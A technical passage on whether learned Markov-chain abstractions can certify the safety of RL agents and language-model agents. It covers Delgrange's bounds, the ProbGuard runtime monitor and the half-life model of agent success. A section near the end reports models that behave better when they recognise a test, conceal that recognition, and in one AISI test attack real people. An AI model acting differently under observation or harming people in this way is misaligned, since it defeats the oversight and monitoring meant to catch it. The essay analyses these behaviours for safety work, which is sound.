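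Ordinary randomness also raises the estimate L̂_P, which stays above zero even for a perfect model because no model can predict a random successor with certainty. For the degrading agent, the expected estimate is 0.090 instead of 0.048, and the bound rises from 0.43 to 0.81. The modified agent, which fails with probability 0.02 per step from both c and r, has an exact merged model with L_P = 0. If operators restart it after each failure, L̂_P still averages 0.038, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is 3.8. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this effect and expect the true loss to be lower than the estimate in many cases.

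### Training the model

The 2021 method, called VAE-MDP, trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and learns to reconstruct it. The training objective is to make the recorded runs as probable as possible under the model. Since the program can't compute that probability directly, it maximises a lower bound on its logarithm, which amounts to minimising the sum of two terms:

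- The distortion is large if a decoder cannot recover the agent's state, action and reward from the latent states.
- The rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoding of the actual next state and the latent model's prediction of it.

A low rate means that the next block is predictable. Training uses the rate as a proxy for L_P, but the theorem does not contain the rate, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate the local losses separately.

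The network often made the next latent state easy to predict by mapping nearly every state to a single latent state, which researchers call posterior collapse. To prevent this, the program initially ignores the rate and rewards the encoder for using many latent states, then phases in the true objective. It also trains more often on steps that come from rarely used latent states or that the model reconstructs badly.

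A second problem was that the latent transition model drew each bit of the next state independently. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez illustrate this with a chain that moves from its first state to a goal with probability 1/2 and to each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4. The best model with independent bits puts probability 1/4 on states that are both goal and unsafe, although the real chain has no such state. It also stays in the first state with probability 3/16, which the real chain never does. The remedy for VAE-MDPs was to replace the learned transition probabilities with estimates made by counting moves between latent states in 200,000 simulated steps.

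Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, replaced this procedure with one whose objective contains the local losses themselves:

$$\text{reconstruction error}+L_R+\beta\,(\mathcal W+L_P).$$

The new term 𝒲 is a Wasserstein distance between the steps that occur under the original policy and those the latent model produces in the long run under the distilled policy. Reducing it makes the distilled policy behave like the original. Two auxiliary networks estimate 𝒲 and L_P, and β weights both terms against reconstruction. The transition model now generates the bits in sequence, with each bit's probability depending on the earlier ones, so it can rule out impossible combinations.

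This objective averages the losses over the states that the original policy visits, but the theorem requires averages over the states that the distilled policy visits. The two averages agree only if the distilled policy generates the data, so the losses the guarantee depends on require a separate estimate after training.

### Results on five control tasks

Both methods were tested on the same five tasks from OpenAI's benchmark collection. The agent balances a pole on a cart in CartPole, drives an underpowered car up a hill in MountainCar, swings a jointed rod upwards in Acrobot and a single rod upwards in Pendulum, and lands a spacecraft in LunarLander. The original policies were neural networks trained with the standard algorithms DQN and SAC.

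In the 2021 experiments, the latent models had between 512 and 65,536 states. The distilled policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, and most models had an estimated transition loss between 0.2 and 0.6. The experiments did not include model checking.

In 2023, the Wasserstein version distilled policies up to ten times faster than the older method. The distilled policies again matched the originals and sometimes did better. When the two methods performed comparably, the new version's losses were close to or lower than the older method's. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez then calculated the discounted probability of failure in the latent models with γ = 0.99. The fifth column below gives the result of applying their theorem to the estimated loss.

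| Task | State coordinates | Latent states | Estimated transition loss | Bound on average failure error | Discounted failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |

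All of these bounds are above 1, so they are uninformative. Even an exact model can get a bound above 1, so the models may still be accurate, but the failure probabilities in the last column have no useful guarantee. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez also compared the expected discounted reward from the starting state in the model and in the real environment, and found differences of 0.04 to 4.3. This is a useful check on the reward, but a model that predicts reward well can still predict failure badly.

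The discount also makes some of the failure figures lower than the actual probability of failure. In Acrobot, the agent fails if the episode ends before it reaches its goal. If episodes end after 500 steps, the discount multiplies the probability of failure by 0.0066, so an agent with a discounted value of 0.0022 could be failing in a third of its episodes.

The published results table does not list verification times, but the size of the latent model was a practical constraint. The 2023 experiments cut LunarLander from 65,536 latent states to 16,384 to make verification more manageable. This reduces a full transition matrix from 4.3 billion entries to 268 million.

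### A danger that the average hides

Suppose an agent in the sound state c enters the degraded state r with probability 0.0001 per step, and always fails on the step after entering r. Operators restart it in c after each failure. The encoder puts c and r in the same block, and the latent model assigns probability zero to leaving this block. This prediction is exactly right in c but completely wrong in r, because the agent always leaves the block from r when it fails.

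The agent spends only about one step in 10,000 in r, so L_P is 0.0001, less than a thousandth of any estimated loss in the table. Yet the true probability of failing within 1,000 steps is 0.095 from c and 1 from r, while in the model it is zero from both.

The theorem still holds. With γ = 0.99, it limits the average error in the discounted failure probability to 0.0099, and the actual average is 0.0098. For r alone, dividing by its share of steps gives a bound of 99, which is uninformative because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee therefore gives no protection when an operator resumes the agent from a saved point in r or an attacker pushes it there.

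Sampling would not reliably reveal the problem either. A test of 33,424 steps contains about three visits to r on average, and none with probability 0.035. The test's margin of error, 0.01, is a hundred times larger than the loss. Training more often on rarely used latent states doesn't help, because r shares its latent state with c. Giving extra weight to badly modelled steps could help, but only after the agent has visited r.

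Delgrange and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by saying that the guarantee is meant to limit the error in states the distilled policy is likely to visit. The division by ξ(s) makes explicit that the guarantee is weaker elsewhere. This is reasonable for judging ordinary performance but less suitable for safety, where the states that matter most may be the ones a good policy almost never visits. A worst-case loss would be 1 in this example and would expose the danger, but samples alone can't establish a maximum over a continuous state space. Interval methods can establish one if the environment has a known mathematical model.

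### The other premises

The discount is the easiest premise to remove. Repeating the proof with the k-step recursion shows that the average error in the probability of failing within k steps is at most kL_P. For the agent with the rare danger, this bound is 0.1 at 1,000 steps, close to the true average error of 0.095. With LunarLander's estimated loss of 0.131, however, the bound exceeds 1 at eight steps.

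More basically, the guarantee applies only to the distilled policy, not the original network. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this, so they test whether the distilled policy performs well enough to replace the original. Similar rewards are not evidence that the original is equally safe. The experiments average rewards over 30 episodes, and a policy that fails in 10% of episodes still has a 4% chance of completing all 30 without a failure.

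They also argue that distillation can make a policy more robust, because the distilled policy takes the same actions throughout a block, whereas the original may react to irrelevant details. Failure to distil a policy can be a sign that the original was fragile. Policies very sensitive to noise, such as those for some robotics simulations, proved difficult to distil.

Ergodicity is a problem for any model with permanent failure, as it was for models with memory. Delgrange and colleagues reply that training normally takes place in episodes, and that restarting after each episode makes the process ergodic. Their 2023 implementation adds a reset state, which the agent enters at the end of each episode and leaves with probability 1/4 at each step. They note that without ergodicity, the guarantees apply only within sets of states that the agent never leaves once it enters them. For the original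 degrading agent, the only such set is F.

Restarts solve the mathematical problem, but the guarantee then depends on the episode length. An agent trained in 200-step episodes may run for days in deployment and spend most of its time in states that short episodes rarely reach. A loss measured on the short episodes would not apply to those longer runs.

The PAC bound also assumes that the successive steps of a long run are independent draws from ξ, because its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples. Real steps depend on each other. Suppose an agent switches between two modes with probability 0.00001 per step, and the loss is zero in one mode and 0.2 in the other. The true average is 0.1, but a run of 33,424 steps stays in a single mode with probability 0.72, and the estimate is then off by 0.1. Under the bound, the probability of an error above 0.01 should be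 at most 0.005. Treating each of many separate episodes as a single sample would avoid this problem but require more data.

### Later work

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) train a single policy instead of distilling a second one from it, so the analyst checks the same policy that runs. Their program alternates between improving this policy, which acts on latent states, and improving the latent model.

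In the experiment, an agent crosses a large grid of rooms while avoiding moving obstacles. The program learns a small policy for each exit of each room. A planner then uses the success probabilities from the latent models to choose a route. DQN on its own never learned to reach the target, even with extra rewards to guide it. The planner and room policies together reached it with high probability, and the observed success rates were close to the predicted ones.

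Combining rooms raises the problem of weights again, because a policy's success in a room depends on where the agent enters, which depends on the planner. The program estimates the entrance probabilities under a random planner to reuse each room's guarantee. The bound on the whole controller still relies on average errors.

Delgrange, one of the method's developers, describes similar limits in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026). He calls current estimates of abstraction error conservative and often static, because they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. In his example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor later finds a shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it and the robot has never encountered them there.

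Delgrange proposes estimating the error separately for different parts of the model and updating these estimates as the agent collects data. A verifier could then mark the shortcut as uncertified, reject a risky policy update or send the agent to gather more data. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the proposal. The approach should work best when the unfamiliar region has its own latent states, as a separate route through a warehouse might. In the example with the rare danger, c and r share a latent state, and nearly all the data for that state come from c, so even a separate error estimate for that state would be close to zero.

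## Markov chains learned from the logs of language-model agents

Analysts of a language-model agent usually have only logs of its earlier runs. *ProbGuard* learns a small Markov chain from such logs and uses it to intervene before the agent does something unsafe. This method works fairly well as a warning system, but treating the chain's probabilities as a safety certificate requires much stronger assumptions, some of which language-model agents violate.

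### From a log to a warning

An expert first writes a safety rule. In the household example, the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. *ProbGuard* extracts the yes-or-no facts in the rule, called predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a block, so three predicates give up to eight. The expert also rules out impossible blocks and impossible moves between them, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

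Counting moves alone would give a permitted move that never occurs in the logs a probability of zero, so the program adds one imaginary observation of every permitted move, a technique called Laplace smoothing. If n_ij of the n_i recorded moves from block i lead to block j, and the expert permits k_i different moves from i, the estimate is

$$\hat P(i,j)=\frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

The model checker PRISM uses this matrix to calculate, for each block, the probability that an agent currently in that block never reaches an unsafe one. When this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor can stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current block and the risky move. In one example, the probability of staying safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the agent gets a warning before it leaves the kitchen with the stove on.

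### Fewer unsafe runs and fewer finished tasks

The household experiments used simulated tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark and an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The program learned a chain for each task from 30 runs. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the unsafe rate that would remain if runs were stopped at random to reach the same completion rate. The calculation assumes that random stopping would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks in the same proportion.

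| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 32.7% |

At the strictest setting, the monitor prevents nearly all unsafe behaviour, but mostly by stopping the agent so often that at least 87% of runs end with neither a violation nor a finished task. The monitor still does better than chance at every threshold, and warning the agent gives a much better trade-off than stopping it.

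The driving experiments used the Apollo simulator, whose driver combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The program again learned from 30 runs per scenario. The table shows how many seconds before a violation the monitor raised the alarm.

| Rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
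| Stop at a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop at a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Avoid collisions, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Avoid collisions, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms in safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor warned before every violation, but at θ = 0.7 it also warned in every safe run, so it did no better than an alarm that always sounds. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One of them came only 0.01 seconds before, which is less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to do its calculation.

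*ProbGuard* describes its probabilities as well calibrated. If they are, more than half of the runs that trigger an alarm at θ = 0.5 should go on to break the rule. The false-alarm test cannot check this because it contains only safe runs.

### What a certificate adds

A warning system only has to rank moments by risk. If it underestimates every probability but ranks the moments correctly, operators can lower the threshold and get the same warnings. A certificate, however, needs the probability itself to be accurate. *ProbGuard* states this goal as a PAC bound, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, the learned chain's failure probability is within ε of the true one.

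*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, which reviews 38 studies, calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety in LLM agents, but notes that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. The PAC bound can support a claim about longer horizons only if there are enough runs, the growth of errors is limited, the blocks form a Markov chain, and the agent behaves in use as it did in the logs.

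### Enough runs

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, *ProbGuard* calculates that the driving scenarios need between 185 and 1,016 runs. The household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs, for a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once. The experiments used 30 runs because they were meant to test whether the warnings are useful, not to certify the chains.

The figure of 185 is what Hoeffding's inequality requires for estimating any single proportion:

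$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 30 runs, the same formula gives ε = 0.25. An ε of 0.01 requires 18,445 runs. If no run fails, an exact calculation gives a tighter bound, but 30 safe runs still show only that the failure probability is at most 0.095, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.001 requires about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Smoothing prevents false estimates of zero but adds error when data are scarce. A set of 30 five-step logs of the degrading agent has a 0.08 probability of containing no failures, and plain counting would then estimate the failure probability as zero. On average, such a set contains 2.4 failures in 147 working steps. Adding one imaginary failure raises the estimated hazard from 0.017 to 0.023 and the five-step failure probability from 0.08 to 0.11. For an agent that fails once in a million steps, the imaginary failure would account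 for almost all of the estimate.

Without smoothing, the learned chain has a convenient property. Suppose all n runs start in the same block and end in either failure or a safe finish. Let N_i be the total number of moves out of block i, and N_iF the number of those that lead to failure. Runs enter each working block as often as they leave it, apart from the start, so the chain's expected number of visits to block i per run is exactly the observed average, N_i/n. The chain's failure probability from the start is therefore

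$$\sum_i\frac{N_i}{n}\cdot\frac{N_{iF}}{N_i}=\frac{\text{number of failed runs}}{n}.$$

The equation holds for any partition, even if the blocks are far from Markov. It also means that the chain adds nothing to the estimate at the start of a run, since counting failed runs gives the same number. The chain is useful only for predictions made during a run, which the equation does not justify.

### How small errors grow

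The stronger guarantee has to account for how much small estimation errors can change the probability of eventual failure. In the earlier example of runs that end in failure or permanent safety with equal probability, suppose each outcome has probability 0.00001 per step. If an analyst estimates 0.000005 for failure and 0.000015 for safety, the calculated probability of eventual failure is a quarter instead of a half.

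*ProbGuard* measures this sensitivity with a conditioning number, which it takes from work published in 2020. Consider the states from which the outcome is still open. Let Cond_ℓ be the lowest probability, over all these states, that the outcome is settled within ℓ steps. If the learned chain allows the same moves as the true one, and the errors in each row add up to at most η, the failure probability is wrong by at most

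$$\frac{\ell\,\eta}{\text{Cond}_\ell}.$$

This resembles the earlier bound of ε times the expected number of steps, because a run lasts at most ℓ/Cond_ℓ steps on average. In the example, the probability that a single step settles the outcome is 0.00002, so errors can grow by a factor of up to 50,000. The actual error is 0.25, which is half the bound.

The conditioning number B is the largest value of ℓ/Cond_ℓ over all target states, where ℓ is the smallest number of steps for which Cond_ℓ is positive. For the household agent, B is between 1 and 481. Its tasks move forward through steps such as picking up an object, opening a cupboard and putting the object inside, so the outcome is settled quickly.

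In the driving scenarios, B is between 10⁷ and 10⁸. The program records the car's block every tenth of a second. The probability that the car stays in the same block exceeds 99.9%, and the probabilities of moving to other blocks are below 0.00001. Two rare moves in a row are enough to make B very large. If their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.00001, the outcome can be settled in two steps with probability 10⁻⁸, so B is 2 × 10⁸.

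The factor is this large partly because of the definition. Such a run lasts only about 101,000 steps on average, and setting ℓ to 100,000 steps instead of two would reduce the factor to about 160,000. But the required number of observations grows with the square of the factor, so even the smaller factor is impractical. With B = 10⁷, the formula requires more than 10¹⁴ recorded moves from every block, and a car making ten moves per second would need over 300,000 years to make that many.

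For driving, *ProbGuard* therefore gives up smoothing and the stronger guarantee and returns to plain counting, which is the source of the figures of 185 to 1,016 runs. With plain counting, however, a move missing from the logs again has probability zero.

### Blocks that hide the time

More data cannot fix a poor choice of blocks. The PAC bound limits the difference between the learned chain and a true Markov chain over the same blocks, but no such true chain exists if the merged process is not Markov. *ProbGuard* acknowledges that an overly coarse abstraction can bias its probabilities and that the PAC guarantee does not cover this bias.

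The kitchen rule shows how the error can arise. The predicate for elapsed time records only whether the ten minutes are over, so an agent that has just left the kitchen is in the same block as one that has been away for nine minutes. Suppose the agent leaves once per run with the stove on, and returns with probability 0.2 in each minute. It breaks the rule if it has not returned after ten minutes, which happens with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. A chain learned from unlimited logs gives the following results:

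| Minutes away | True probability of a violation | Learned chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| 9 | 0.800 | 0.107 |

The chain's estimate of the probability of staying safe is correct when the agent leaves the kitchen but becomes increasingly wrong afterwards, which also makes it useless for warnings. With θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes every time the agent leaves. With θ = 0.7, it never intervenes, even though the true probability drops below 0.7 after five minutes.

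*ProbGuard* already solves this problem for traffic rules with deadlines. When a light turns yellow, a ten-second countdown starts in steps of a tenth of a second, and the monitor combines the remaining time with the current block. A ten-minute countdown would make the kitchen model exact, because the agent's chance of returning is the same in every minute.

A countdown adds only information about time, but the agent's chance of returning may also depend on its current task or on an instruction it received an hour ago. The predicates can miss such facts because they come from the safety rule, which defines violations without describing what makes them likely. Finding the missing facts requires the kind of test described earlier or an expert who knows the agent well.

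### Agents that can tell a test from real use

Even with good blocks and unlimited data, a chain describes the agent only under the conditions that produced the logs. Developers often collect logs in simulations and tests. By default, *ProbGuard* samples the inputs uniformly, while real users may ask for some tasks far more often than others. An analyst who knows the real frequencies can correct for this difference. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, is much harder to correct for.

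Evaluation awareness acts as a hidden variable. The block in which the stove is on and the agent is in the kitchen includes both cases where the model takes the kitchen to be simulated and cases where it does not. If the model behaves differently in the two cases, the block's transition probabilities depend on how often each occurs, and those frequencies can change completely when the agent is deployed.

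In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat. Some prompts began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one environment.

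Suppose an analyst learned a chain from Fable 5.2's runs with the added line. With ample data, the chain would give a cheating probability of 0.07, and a PAC bound with ε = 0.1 would put the true value at no more than 0.17. But the cheating probability without the line is 0.34, and more runs with the line would only make the analyst more confident in an estimate that doesn't hold without it. With logs from both conditions, the analyst could give an interval from 0.07 to 0.34, which covers any mixture of the two. The real range may be wider, because the model may also suspect a test when no one mentions one.

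The error can also go in either direction. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A belief that nothing is real can therefore accompany harmful behaviour as well as good behaviour. The belief does not explain all the attacks, since the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people.

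One remedy is to record the hidden variable and add it to the blocks, as with the health check for the degrading agent, but the agent's text is a poor source for that variable. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A predicate that searches the logs for such disclosures would miss most cases.

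Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, may reveal more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that used such tools. The audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts. The corresponding figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An analyst would need this information to correct a Markov chain.

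The problem is probably getting worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of having one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties this practice relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected. This leaves an analyst with fewer ways to find out what the blocks have merged.

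The monitor can also change the agent's behaviour. *ProbGuard* learns its chain from runs without interventions and does not update it during use. Once it adds a warning to the prompt, the agent acts on text that did not occur in the logs, so the chain's next prediction describes a different policy from the one now acting. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* shows how large the effect of an intervention can be, though the evidence is thin because it comes from a single study. A filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

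### Using the model's own probabilities

An analyst with access to a language model's token probabilities can build a chain from them directly, without logs or sampling error. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with a tool called LLMChecker. Each state is the entire text so far, so the chain is Markov by construction.

To limit the number of states, the tool follows only the most probable tokens at each step. It adds tokens until their total probability reaches α or there are k of them. All remaining probability goes to a terminal state. For Google's Gemma model, it takes three tokens on average to reach a total probability of α = 0.9. A model checker then calculates, for example, the probability that the text becomes biased within L tokens.

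This method treats the omitted tokens more carefully than the earlier shortcut, which kept only a policy's most probable action. The probability of bad text along the followed paths is a lower bound on the true probability, and adding the probability of the terminal states gives an upper bound. But the gap between the bounds widens quickly. If the followed tokens cover 90% of the probability at every step, the terminal states hold 65% of it after ten tokens and 88% after twenty. The number of texts is also a problem, since three tokens per step give about 59,000 different texts of ten tokens and 3.5 billion of twenty. The method is therefore far from able to handle an agent that writes thousands of tokens and waits for replies from its tools.

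### The half-life of an agent

The coarsest possible model has one working block and one failed block, with a fixed hazard of moving from the first to the second. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for AI agents on research-engineering tasks. He measures a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it, and assumes that an agent still working has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Failure here means not completing the task, which need not be dangerous.

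If h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}.$$

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* compares h to the half-life of a radioactive atom. However long the agent has been working, it has a 50% chance of working another h minutes without failing. One possible reason is that a task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them can end the attempt.

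The model fitted the data reasonably well, but in February 2026 Ord largely withdrew it. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses a new analysis of the same kind of data, from the evaluation group METR. It uses the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter k for how the hazard changes:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. An extra parameter always improves the fit, so a better fit alone would be weak evidence. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower hazards overall but similar values of k.

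The difference hardly matters near h and becomes large far away from it. For an agent with h = 60 minutes, the formulas give these task lengths:

| | 99% success | 80% success | 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| k = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 7.4 hours |
| k = 0.37 | 0.04 seconds | 3 minutes | 26 hours |

The constant-hazard model underestimates success on tasks longer than h and overestimates it on shorter ones. Safety analysts usually care about high success rates, where the model overestimates success. The Weibull distribution may also be wrong at these rates. A log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better and gives a task length for 99% success that is twenty times as long. Ord concludes that such figures are very uncertain.

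A value of k below 1 also does not show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. The data give success rates on tasks of different lengths, but not the time at which each failed attempt went wrong. If some tasks suit the agent and others do not, pooling them can produce a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each task, as with the company's two kinds of agents. An operator who relaxes supervision after an hour without failure needs to know which explanation is correct, and needs logs with the time of each failure to find out.
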